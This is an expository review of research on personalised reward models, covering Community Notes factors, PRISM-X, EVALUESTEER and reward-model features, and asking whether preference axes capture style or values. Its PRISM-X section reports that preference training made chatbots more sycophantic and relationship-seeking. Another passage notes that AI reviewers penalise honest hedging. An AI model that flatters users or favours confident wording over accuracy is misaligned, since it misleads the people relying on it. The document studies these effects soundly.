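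The incident is an extreme case of an axis that reflects formatting and not anyone's taste. The axis did separate the texts, and it predicted the recorded choices almost perfectly. Such high accuracy is a warning sign in data where people often disagree. In the PRISM analysis by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, a shared model ordered only 65.8% of pairs correctly. Subtler differences in how a dataset's chosen and rejected responses were prepared could produce a misleading axis that is harder to detect.

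### Rotating the axes

Even with clean data, it may be impossible to say what "axis 1" of a low-rank model means. When weights can be negative, as in Reward Basis Decomposition, many different sets of axes give identical predictions.

Ada and Ben from the earlier example agree about length and have opposite tastes in religious advice. Suppose we replace the length and religion axes with two others at 45 degrees to them. One rewards replies for being longer and more religious, and the other for being shorter and more religious. The table gives Ada's and Ben's weights on each pair of axes, chosen so that both pairs produce the same scores.

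| | Length | Religious advice | Longer and more religious | Shorter and more religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

If one reply is one unit longer and one unit more religious than another, Ada's score for it is higher by 1 + 2 = 3 on the original axes. On the new axes, the reply is 2 units further along the first and no further along the second, so her score is higher by 1.5 × 2 = 3. For Ben, the difference is 1 − 2 = −1 on the original axes and −0.5 × 2 = −1 on the new ones. The two descriptions give the same score difference for every pair of replies, so no amount of voting data could show that one of them is correct.

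However, the two descriptions lead to different conclusions about style, because the share of disagreement on each axis depends on which axes are used. On the original axes, Ada and Ben have the same weight on axis 1, so all their disagreement is on axis 2. On the new axes, their weights differ by 2 on each axis, so their disagreement is split equally between the two.

LoRe requires non-negative weights, which rules out many rotations but does not make the axes unique. Each person's taste must lie between the base tastes. If we moved the base tastes further apart, everyone would still lie between them, and different weights would give the same predictions.

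Some quantities don't depend on the choice of axes. Ada's complete direction is the same in both descriptions, and so is the difference between hers and Ben's, which here lies entirely along religious advice. Researchers can therefore apply PCA to people's directions instead of to the responses. The first component is then the direction in which people's tastes differ most, which is closer to what most people mean by an axis of preference variation. Eldagla and colleagues recommend finding interpretable axes this way, then rotating them to make them clearer. This approach can be informative only if the personal directions contain more than noise. The result also depends on the scale of the embedding, and researchers still have to interpret each direction.

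### The Community Notes factor

A similar method has produced an axis that clearly concerns politics. Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, is a fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how the system analyses these ratings. It predicts rater u's rating of note n, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

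rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the same for all ratings, i_u is the rater's general leniency, and i_n is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis. If a note is at 0.5, their product adds 0.4 to the prediction for a rater at 0.8 and subtracts 0.4 for a rater at −0.8. This is a low-rank model with one axis and weights that can be negative.

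The formula separates the average preference from the spread between raters. If everyone dislikes a badly written note, i_n is low and the factor is unaffected. If half the raters like a note and the other half don't, the product f_u × f_n has to account for the split. The fitting procedure penalises i_u and i_n five times as heavily as the factors, so the fit attributes as much of the variation as it can to viewpoint first. The original version displayed a note if i_n was at least 0.40, which generally required approval from raters on both sides of the axis.

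The system receives no labels marking raters or notes as left-wing or right-wing. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) refitted the model to 133 million ratings and compared the axis with independent measures of politics. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members were on the other. The axis also matched the main political division in the other 12 countries studied, although in some, such as Japan and Brazil, it partly reflected attitudes towards elites.

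Wojcik and colleagues used one axis because a second added little with their small dataset. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether this was still true of the much larger data from 2026. The typical error in predicting held-out ratings, on the scale from 0 to 1, was 0.377 with no axes, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second axis helped, but the third added almost nothing.

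The rotation problem arises with two axes. Andreou and Sirivianos solve it by choosing the directions along which the notes' positions vary most, as PCA does. They interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. Notes about COVID and notes about Ukraine have the most extreme average positions on the second axis.

To check that the second axis reflected more than certain topics, they refitted the model without notes about COVID or Ukraine. Raters' positions on the second axis, learned from eight other topics, still helped to predict how they rated notes on those two. This is strong evidence that raters differ in a second, lasting way. The evidence that the axis was named correctly is weaker, because the second axis in the refitted model correlated about equally with both of the original axes.

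Andreou and Sirivianos also randomly shuffled the ratings so they no longer reflected anyone's views. A model with two axes still split the variance evenly between them, but it predicted held-out ratings no better than a model with no axes. An axis can therefore account for a large share of the variance without representing any real difference between people. The same caution applies to principal components ranked by variance, including those of Luo and colleagues.

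### Why the notes reveal politics

The most important difference between Community Notes and chatbot data is what people rate. Political content accounts for 77% of the ratings Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed, and a note usually takes a side on whether a post is misleading. Most Arena prompts ask for information, writing, advice or code, and chatbots tend to answer from a similar outlook. Notes are also short, which leaves less room for differences in length and structure. Political positions vary a lot among the notes and style varies relatively little, whereas the opposite is true of ordinary chatbot responses.

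The datasets also differ in how many ratings they contain and how often people rated the same items. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, the average rater had rated about 200 notes and the average note had about 90 ratings. The model can therefore estimate a note's position from who liked it, without using the text, so stray brackets could not have created an axis as they did in LoRe. In PRISM, people hardly ever judged the same responses, so a reward model has to rely on embeddings and can learn only distinctions that the embeddings represent well.

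Community Notes raters may also be more divided than chatbot users. They volunteer, and they mostly rate notes they come across while browsing, so people with strong views on a subject may rate more notes about it. They also judge whether a correction is helpful, while chatbot users choose an answer for themselves.

The notes and the chatbot data differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much each difference matters. But a simple factor model can recover an axis of values from ratings alone, so the lack of a clear value axis in chatbot data isn't an inherent limitation of such methods. Chatbot users might still differ mainly in their style preferences, even if the replies they rated varied as much in politics as the notes do.

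## Whether a person's own axis predicts that person's choices

In Community Notes, raters' positions on two axes helped predict how they rated notes that were not used to fit the model. An axis meant to describe how chatbot users differ should pass the same test before anyone debates whether it is about style or values.

An axis can fit a person's past choices without predicting new ones. Suppose someone has made 225 choices between pairs of replies, and an embedding represents each reply with 4,096 numbers. Some direction in that space will almost always match all 225 choices, even if the person flipped a coin every time. We could still read the replies at either end of a direction fitted to coin flips and name it "formal versus casual" or "religious versus secular", but the name would describe a chance pattern, and the direction would be right only half the time on new pairs.

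If a direction fitted to Ada's choices captures something personal, it should predict her choices on new pairs better than a direction fitted to everybody's choices, and better than one fitted to Ben's. Predicting them better than chance is not enough, because people share many tastes. The direction may beat chance only because Ada dislikes unhelpful replies, as nearly everyone does.

### Splitting taste into a shared part and a personal part

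Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to make these comparisons. In their model, person u's score for a response is

score_u = e · V(w + δ_u).

Here e is the response's embedding, V is a set of K directions, and w lists one weight for each direction. V and w are the same for everyone, while δ_u lists person u's deviations from the weights in w. Deviations can be negative, so two people can have opposite tastes along the same direction.

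The average weights for Ada, Ben and Cleo were 1.0 for length and 0.1 for religious advice, so w = (1.0, 0.1). Ada's own weights were 1.0 and 2.0, so her deviation from w is (0, 1.9). Ben's deviation is (0, −2.1). Setting every deviation to zero gives all three the same weights, so the model predicts the same choice for each.

The researchers estimate V, w and all the deviations together under the Bradley-Terry rule. Separate penalties limit the size of the shared and personal parts, so the model is less likely to fit random choices as personal tastes. To measure what the personal terms contribute, the researchers compare the full model's accuracy on new conversation turns with its accuracy when every deviation is zero.

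### Results on PRISM and Community Alignment

The main test used 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 preference pairs each. A pretrained reward model predicted 64% of their held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 67%. LoRe matched 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, so it had mostly memorised its training data.

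All of the improvement over the pretrained model came from the shared direction. The personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across runs.

Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the penalty on personal deviations had suppressed real differences. They tried nine strengths, including no penalty, and none produced a gain. The personal terms also didn't help for the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs, or for the 37 with at least 250. These counts may overstate how much information the model had about each person. Annotators chose one reply out of four, which yields up to three pairs with the same winner, so 225 pairs could come from as few as 75 choices.

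In another experiment, the researchers fitted the shared part to 140 annotators, froze it, and estimated deviations for 60 new people from a few of their choices. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6% of the new people's choices.

| Pairs from the new person | Accuracy with a personal deviation | Change from the shared direction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 |
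| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 |

Adapting to a new person never improved predictions, and with five or ten pairs it mostly fitted noise. The shared direction predicted these new people's choices as accurately as it predicted the choices of the people it was learned from.

PRISM gave the same result with less data per person. Among 1,029 participants, a direction fitted to a person's own choices predicted their held-out choices no better than a direction fitted to the choices of another participant picked at random.

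### Planted preferences

Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on data in which they had planted personal tastes, because a method that finds no such tastes may be unable to detect them.

Sixty invented users each liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and all of them judged the same 1,200 responses. If each user had seen only responses written for them, one shared direction could have predicted every choice by detecting which responses were written to please. On one split of the data, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On the real data, this advantage was about zero.

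The researchers also added an artificial preference to PRISM itself. They took the embedding differences between real chosen and rejected replies, removed any existing preference along one direction, and added one that pointed opposite ways for two groups of users. Accuracy was 54% without the artificial preference and 83% with it, although the model had only 15 pairs per user. PRISM's short user histories are therefore enough to reveal some personal preferences.

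But the planted tastes were much easier to find than real ones are likely to be. The invented users never made mistakes, and the researchers left out pairs where a user had almost no preference. In PRISM, the weakest planted preference they report was half as long as a typical difference between two replies. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an arbitrary direction usually captures about 1/64 of a difference's length, so the planted signal was around 32 times as strong as that. A real taste for lists is only one of many reasons for a choice, and it has no effect when neither reply contains a list.

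The method could also predict users' choices well without always identifying their tastes. For about half of the invented users, the direction it recovered was closer to another user's planted direction than to their own. Eldagla and colleagues accept that the real data could contain weaker tastes, or tastes that this embedding represents differently.

### Concept vectors

The shared direction did predict new choices, so Eldagla and colleagues examined what it represents by comparing it with concept vectors, which are directions in embedding space built from examples. To make the one for confidence, they had a language model write pairs of responses that differed only in how confident they sounded. They then subtracted the average embedding of the unconfident versions from that of the confident versions, which gave a vector pointing from unconfident to confident text.

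The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The table gives the cosine between each concept vector and the shared direction from Community Alignment. For six concepts, the researchers had a different language model write a new set of examples from the same prompt. The last column gives the cosine between the two versions of each of these concepts.

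| Concept | Cosine with the shared direction | Cosine between the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.758 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | – |
| Fluency | 0.062 | 0.775 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.831 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.930 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.248 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | – |
| Sycophancy | −0.032 | – |
| Safety | 0.030 | – |
| Values | 0.030 | – |
| Creativity | −0.022 | 0.953 |

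The first seven concepts align with the shared direction more than random directions do. When the researchers removed the part of the shared direction that came from the pretrained reward model, only the first five still did: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. Formatting and fluency are mainly style, and confidence can be either style or substance.

All of these alignments are small. A cosine of 0.077 means that confidence accounts for 0.6% of the shared direction's squared length. But cosines can understate how similarly two directions score pairs of replies. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared direction separately to two halves of the annotators, the two results had a cosine of only 0.37, yet their scores for new pairs had a correlation of 0.92. This can happen when two directions differ mainly along dimensions on which the replies hardly vary.

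A more serious problem is that a concept vector partly reflects the model that wrote the examples. The average cosine between versions, in the last column of the table, is 0.667. Estimation error does not explain this, because two halves of the same model's examples gave cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. The average would be 0.85 without the concept of repetition, whose two versions point in partly opposite directions even though both sets of examples looked correct to the researchers. One model might, for example, show repetition by restating a point in new words, and the other by copying a sentence.

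When a vector's alignment with the shared direction is tiny, even a closely matching version of that vector can align quite differently. The two formatting vectors have a cosine of 0.93 with each other, but if one has a cosine of 0.053 with the shared direction, the other's could geometrically be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.42. In practice, the order of the concepts stayed the same with the second model's examples, but diversity was no longer distinguishable from a random direction.

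Other studies have found concept vectors more robust, but they tested different things. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) changed the model that judged and filtered the examples for personality traits, and the resulting directions stayed similar. *PERSONA* (2026) changed the model that wrote the prompts used to bring out a trait, and the vectors still steered a chatbot's personality well. Two vectors can both make a chatbot friendlier without pointing in the same direction, so successful steering does not show that a label is accurate.

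The label "values" is especially weak here because the vectors for values and safety have a cosine of 0.98 in this set of concepts, so the method can barely distinguish them. A single vector also cannot represent both Ada's values and Ben's. More fundamentally, the shared direction describes average preference rather than differences between people.

Reply length did not explain the shared direction's accuracy. On 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, always picking the reply with more words would have matched 50.8% of choices. Annotators may still have cared about length, since opposite tastes could have cancelled out or the longer replies could have had other faults.

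### PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues tested personal adaptation with chatbots instead of reward models. For *PRISM-X*, 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, returned about two years later to try models trained on their earlier ratings. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same model after training on everyone's PRISM ratings together.
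- The personal model was trained on the same ratings, but also learned ten artificial tokens for each person, which it reads before that person's prompt.
- The prompted model received a written description of the participant, based either on demographics or on a summary of their earlier ratings and conversations.

The personal tokens are lists of numbers that no one can interpret. Training builds each person's tokens by mixing shared components with weights specific to that person, much as a low-rank reward model blends base tastes.

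Participants held four conversations, one for each of PRISM's three kinds of topic and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each, they chose among four replies to their opening prompt, then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes and rated them.

| Model | Chosen after the opening prompt | Rating compared with the base model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
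| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on preferences raised ratings, but about three quarters of the gain did not require any personal information. Participants rated the personal model 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model. When their opening choice was one of these two, they chose the personal model 53% of the time, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When they ranked the models after the full conversations, there was no clear difference in how often each came first.

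The study also lacks a control in which people use someone else's tokens. The personal and pooled models differ in training method as well as in their information about the user, so some of the 1.46 points may come from the training method. Kirk and colleagues offer a reason the true benefit of personalization might be small. People who want different things often ask about different things, so a pooled model can learn to adapt to the prompt without any information about who wrote it.

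Both trained models wrote longer replies than the base model, averaging about 355 characters after the opening prompt compared with 306. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. When the researchers adjusted for length, the personal model still beat the base model, and the pooled model's advantage shrank more than the personal model's.

Kirk and colleagues found other changes when they used GPT-5.4 to score the conversations from 1 to 10. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement and flattery, and relationship-seeking means acting like a friend instead of a tool. The final column is a rough measure of how much each trait contributed, calculated by multiplying the change in the trait by its effect on ratings with length held fixed.

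| Trait | Change after training | Rating points per unit of the trait | Contribution in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The trait with the largest contribution, specificity, concerns content because it separates concrete advice from platitudes. Sycophancy is also partly about content, because agreeing with a user's mistaken claim changes what the reply asserts. So the training did more than lengthen replies. But these are again average preferences, and the study does not report which traits the personal tokens adjusted for different people.

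### Six axes from people's written wishes

The same participants had described in their own words how an AI should behave, and these descriptions can be used to find axes without using the participants' choices. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 turn each description into pairs of opposites, such as warm versus robotic, and grouped the pairs into six clusters. The last column gives each cluster's classification under the earlier test for style.

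| Axis | From | To | Style or substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Short and direct | Elaborate and exploratory | Either |
| Civility | Polite | Blunt or rude | Mostly style |
| Human warmth | Friendly and empathetic | Distant and machine-like | Either |
| Factual honesty | Accurate and evidence-based | Speculative or fabricated | Substance |
| Neutrality | Balanced | Partisan | Substance |
| Content restriction | Strict safety limits | Uncensored | Substance, often values |

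People's wishes clearly extend beyond style, but many people can mention an axis without disagreeing about it. Few people are likely to ask for fabricated information, so factual honesty may mostly be something everybody wants. People are more likely to disagree about brevity, warmth and content restriction, because they can sensibly want either end of those axes.

None of the six axes is about religion or moral outlook. This may be because the question was which principles the AI should follow whatever the task. Someone who wants religious comfort after a death might not list it as a principle for every conversation.

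Two years later, 92% of the participants agreed that their original description still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it when given the chance. Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured how closely each PRISM reply resembled the participant's description, but adding this measure to a shared model improved its ordering of reply pairs by only 0.06 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An axis of stated wishes can therefore be meaningful and lasting without predicting which of two ordinary replies someone will pick.

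### Why real differences barely improve prediction

These weak results seem to conflict with evidence that people differ consistently in their tastes for length and lists. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues predicted people's later choices better by adding a single personal weight for prose versus lists. Reward Basis Decomposition found no personal tastes in the same dataset, so it apparently missed at least one real taste. The studies used different embeddings and selected different annotators and prompts, but the way they searched for personal tastes probably also helps explain the different results.

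Movva and colleagues had already found the feature on which annotators differed most, so they had to estimate only one number per person. With K = 8, Reward Basis Decomposition estimates eight numbers per person and must also learn the eight directions, which contain 32,768 numbers in total. With K = 1, it estimates one number per person, but that number can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the shared direction, so it cannot represent someone who agrees with everyone else except about lists.

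Small differences are also hard to measure for any one person. The share of variation in people's estimated weights that reflects real differences is τ² / (τ² + s²), where τ is the true spread between people and s is the standard error of one person's estimate. For a feature measured in standard deviations, s is at best about 2/√n after n comparisons. The table applies the formula to three spreads from Community Alignment, using the median number of comparisons per person in PRISM (19) and in Community Alignment (67).

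| Feature | Spread | Real share after 19 comparisons | Real share after 67 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose versus lists | 0.42 | 46% | 75% |
| Sustainability | 0.22 | 19% | 45% |
| Feature with the smallest spread | 0.08 | 3% | 10% |

After 67 comparisons, an estimate of a person's taste for lists is mostly signal, while an estimate of their taste for the feature people differ on least is 90% noise. A method that adjusts many weights at once therefore risks adding more error than information. For example, in the PRISM simulations by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations had a correlation of at most 0.13, even when the true differences between people were doubled.

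Knowing a person's taste on one feature perfectly would not improve predictions much either. The feature for prose versus lists is active in 16% of pairs. If the replies in such a pair differ in nothing else, a model shared by all annotators always predicts the list. The 18% of annotators who prefer prose mostly do so only mildly and would choose it about 63% of the time, so knowing their taste would raise accuracy on their choices from 37% to 63%. Over all pairs and annotators, the gain is 0.16 × 0.18 × 0.26, or about 0.8 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 0.2 points for sustainability, which is active in 13% of pairs and divides people less.

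Accuracy is also insensitive, because it changes only when the predicted winner changes. Suppose a shared model gives Ada a 60% chance of picking a reply and a personal model correctly raises this to 80%. Both models predict the same winner, so they are equally accurate. Movva and colleagues measured AUC, which can improve with better probabilities even if no predicted winner changes. This may be another reason they detected a gain.

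Some choices are unpredictable whatever the model predicting them knows. In *PRISM-X*, participants both rated and ranked the four models after each conversation. They ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time, although they gave both answers within minutes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined inconsistent annotators in PRISM and another dataset, PluriHarms, and could not predict inconsistency from demographics or from psychological and behavioural traits. Inconsistency appeared to depend on the topic as well as the person, so removing a few careless annotators would not solve the problem.

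Users whose tastes change from one conversation to the next would also be harder to learn from. In the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, learning from 40 choices achieved 58% of the additional benefit of knowing a user's tastes perfectly, but the simulated users' tastes never changed.

Only narrow, concrete personal information improved predictions. In Community Alignment, it was a taste for lists. In PRISM, it was past feedback about length, formatting and refusals, which added 0.13 points. Most of this information concerns style. However, the estimated 0.2-point gain from knowing everyone's taste for sustainability is about as large as the random variation between runs of Reward Basis Decomposition, so this test would probably miss a value difference of that size even if it were real and lasting.

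## Reward models when style and values pull apart

An axis that predicts people's choices may still be hard to name, because style and values often vary together in ordinary replies. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, the traditional answer about mitochondria was also the ornate one.

Suppose Ada judges pairs of replies in which the religious reply is always the warmer one. A reward model has a weight a for religious advice and a weight b for warmth. If the replies in each pair differ by one unit in both, their scores always differ by a + b. Ada picks the religious reply 88% of the time, so a + b = 2, but we can't tell from her choices how much of the 2 belongs to each weight. The split matters when she compares a brisk religious reply with a warm secular one, because their scores then differ by a − b.

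| Weight on religion (a) | Weight on warmth (b) | Predicted chance that Ada picks the brisk religious reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 12% |

All three rows fit Ada's earlier choices equally well. If the first row is true but the model learns the third, a researcher will conclude that Ada and Ben differ in their taste for warmth, when they differ over religion. A few exceptions to the pattern don't help much, because with three pairs that set warmth against religion, the standard error of a − b is at least 1.2.

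Researchers can separate style from values by rewriting a response so that only its style or only its stance changes. They can also pair a value with a style in the training examples, then reverse the pairing in the test.

### Values against style in EVALUESTEER

Ghate and colleagues used the rewriting approach. They chose 18 of about 94,000 World Values Survey respondents, with different combinations of values that covered all four quadrants of the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. They combined each person's values with each of 16 invented sets of style preferences to create 288 simulated users.

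They then matched 24 survey statements with prompts from PRISM, such as "Should I believe in God?" GPT-4o wrote two opposing replies to each prompt. The rewrites produced two contrasting versions of each reply for each style dimension. The table shows how far the versions differed.

| Style dimension | Measure | Averages for the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Words per reply | 218 and 49 |
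| Reading difficulty | US school grade needed to follow the text | 21.9 and 10.8 |
| Confidence | Rate of hedging words | 0.003 and 0.069 |
| Warmth | Positive sentiment, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 and 0.70 |

The researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always picked the right reply when given only the relevant value and style preferences. Three annotators also checked 200 replies. They agreed 98.8% of the time on whether a reply had the intended style, but only 84.4% on whether it expressed the intended value.

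The rewrites for verbosity changed more than style. The model had instructions to keep the same meaning in both versions, but also to add examples, background and supporting details to the longer one. The stance stays fixed, so the comparison still separates verbosity from values, but it doesn't separate verbosity from the amount of information.

The researchers tested four language models acting as judges and two trained reward models on 165,888 preference pairs, in which the replies differed either in stance or only in style. With no information about the user, the best model picked the right reply 42% of the time. With the user's full profile, it reached about 75%. With only the relevant preferences, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers had filtered the conversations that way. The models could therefore recognise the values and styles, but had trouble finding the relevant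 statements in a profile that contained about 200 on values and four on style.

The two trained reward models reached only about 59% and 63% accuracy with the full profile. The style statements helped them more than the value statements did. Accuracy for the better model, Skywork-Qwen, was about 45% with no profile, 52% with the value statements and 60% with the style statements. The judges instead gained more from the value statements.

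In the most direct test, reward models chose between a reply that matched only the user's values and one that matched only their preferred style. The models had the full profile and no instruction about which part mattered more. They picked the reply with the preferred style about 66% of the time on average, and Skywork-Qwen picked it about 73% of the time. The models still favoured style when the researchers cut the profile to four value statements and four style statements, so the length of the value section doesn't explain the result.

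A likelier explanation is that the differences in style were easier to notice. One reply to the question about God describes faith as a source of strength, and the other gives equal space to friendship, hobbies and secular philosophy, but both call belief a personal matter. Their tones differ much more, with one gushing and the other formal. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that a reply they count as misaligned is sometimes only more neutral. The result might have been different if the replies had disagreed more sharply about values.

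It also isn't clear that following style was a mistake, because the profiles don't rank a user's values above their style preferences and no real person chose between the replies. The experiment shows what these models follow when style and values conflict, but most users might want something different.

The models did respond to values when they had no profile. All six tended to score secular replies higher, and they moderately favoured self-expression. Most also gave higher scores to verbose, formal and difficult text, though Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured concise replies. GPT-4.1 Mini clearly favoured confident wording, but the paper is inconsistent about whether most of the others did. A chatbot trained on such scores would probably become more secular and wordier, which would leave later annotators with fewer traditional replies to choose.

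### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model infers when a value and a surface feature always occur together in a user's choices. For example, the model might read a series of choices in which one user always picks a formal AI tool that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. It must then predict whether the same user would pick an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

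The benchmark uses 11 values, such as fidelity, tradition and universalism. Six come from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It combines them with 20 pairs of opposite surface features in eight areas, including healthcare, law and education. The researchers gave each model 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices before each test question.

The nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference between the two cues. Every model was below 50%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Telling them to generalise the deeper value raised it only to 33%.

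The number of examples made almost no difference, as the calculation for Ada would suggest. When the value and the surface feature coincide in every choice, forty choices are no more useful than five for telling which one matters. The examples don't logically determine a correct answer, so the 30% measures the assumptions a model brings to ambiguous evidence. Ada's reward model could make the same kind of assumption and mistake her religious preference for a taste in tone.

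The rate also varied by value, from well below average for fidelity and self-improvement to 51% for tradition. In an exploratory analysis, models were more likely to follow values they rated as unpopular and distinctive, possibly because a distinctive value is easier to recognise in a list of choices.

To check that the options expressed the intended values, the researchers tested whether participants who knew which value a user preferred could predict the matching choice. They did so 91% of the time. But these participants didn't have to work out the value from examples, and their options didn't set that value against the user's usual surface feature. No people took the same test as the models, so we can't tell whether 30% is unusually low.

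Some of the surface features also don't fit the earlier definition of style. In one example, one legal tool adapts to its user while another keeps to fixed methods, which is a difference in what the tools do. Ashkinaze and colleagues add that a perfect link between a value and a surface feature is a worst case, and that learning from examples in a prompt may differ from training on a large dataset. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind current ones.

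### Confident wording and perceived accuracy

Tone can also affect how accurate people think a reply is. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and writing how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the replies, another marked errors, and a third rated their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also marked errors in a subset of the replies.

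Crowdworkers missed some factual errors in all kinds of replies, but they missed more in assertive ones. They also thought cautious replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious replies tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Across all replies, the correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68. Better replies may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that people like an assertive tone for its own sake. The error judgments suggest that some people who choose a confident reply are trying to choose an accurate one. An axis for confidence could then separate people who can check a claim from people who can't, even if they all want accurate replies.

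The experiment also shows how hard it is to change only the tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so it changed how often the models answered as well as how they sounded. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested language models that review academic papers, using versions of each paper rewritten to sound more or less confident. It also varied hedges, such as "may", and boosters, such as "clearly", separately. More hedging consistently lowered the scores. Boosters did not reliably raise them, and adding boosters to an already hedged paper lowered its score with all three AI reviewers. These models therefore seem to prefer confidence mainly because they score hedging lower. This can penalise accuracy, since a hedge can be part of an honest claim.

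### Features inside reward models

Researchers can also examine a reward model's internals to see which features affect its scores. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes SARM, a reward model that makes this easier. SARM takes a language model's representation of a response from halfway through the model and uses a sparse autoencoder to convert it into features. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any response. The score is a weighted sum of the active features. GPT-4o named the features after reading text that activated them. The table shows the four examples from the main part of the paper.

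| GPT-4o's label | Weight × 10,000 | Some of the text that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | The final answer to a chemistry problem |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | A warning about sensitive information; a polite offer to answer more questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | A joke about nationalities in a bar; advice on keeping a low profile |
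| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | Instructions for deleting evidence of a theft |

Three of the labels concern ethics or harm, so reward models appear to respond to more than formatting. But four chosen examples can't be used to estimate what share of the score comes from style. The labels are also uncertain, because the polite closing offer has no obvious connection to ethics and a feature that responds to it may partly track courtesy.

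The researchers also changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe replies. Scores for safe replies to safety-related prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. This confirms that the feature is active mainly in such replies, but a feature for polite refusals might behave the same way.

Editing the text is a stronger check on a label. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads two responses and proposes behaviours that might have earned one of them a higher score. The researchers test each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score.

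GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35 to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. The best explainer trained on the results of such edits passed 48% of the time.

Some of those failures may come from the edits, because a rewrite meant to remove flattery might also shorten the reply or fix its grammar. He and colleagues mention an earlier method that corrects for this by rewriting the text twice. The second rewrite restores the original property, so both versions compared contain the side effects of rewriting.

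*SteerRM* avoids part of the naming problem by finding formatting features from paired rewrites. This approach suits formatting because bullet points are easy to remove without changing the content. It would be harder to use for values, since changing a reply's stance usually means changing many of its words and arguments.

Reward models also differ in which features they rely on. *BiasReducer* (2026) learned corrections for separate attributes in five reward models and used them to reduce unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy. The most effective corrections differed by reward model and dataset. A strong style feature in one reward model may therefore come from how that model learned, so it is weak evidence about the people whose votes trained it.

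### Personal preferences without the user's profile

A test of personal taste should be hard for a model that has no information about the person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of replies to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came with criteria for satisfying the user who asked it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that met the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them.

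If the criteria were purely personal, a model without the user's profile would be right about half the time. Gemini 3 Flash was right 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. The best of the trained reward models scored 66 to 75%, and most other general-purpose models scored in the 60s.

Suppose a model decides some pairs perfectly from tastes that everyone shares and guesses on the rest. A score of 70% would then mean that shared tastes decide 40% of the pairs, and a score of 75% would mean 50%. Ma and colleagues agree that the personal criteria partly overlap with what people generally like, and they report further analyses that rule out stylistic shortcuts.

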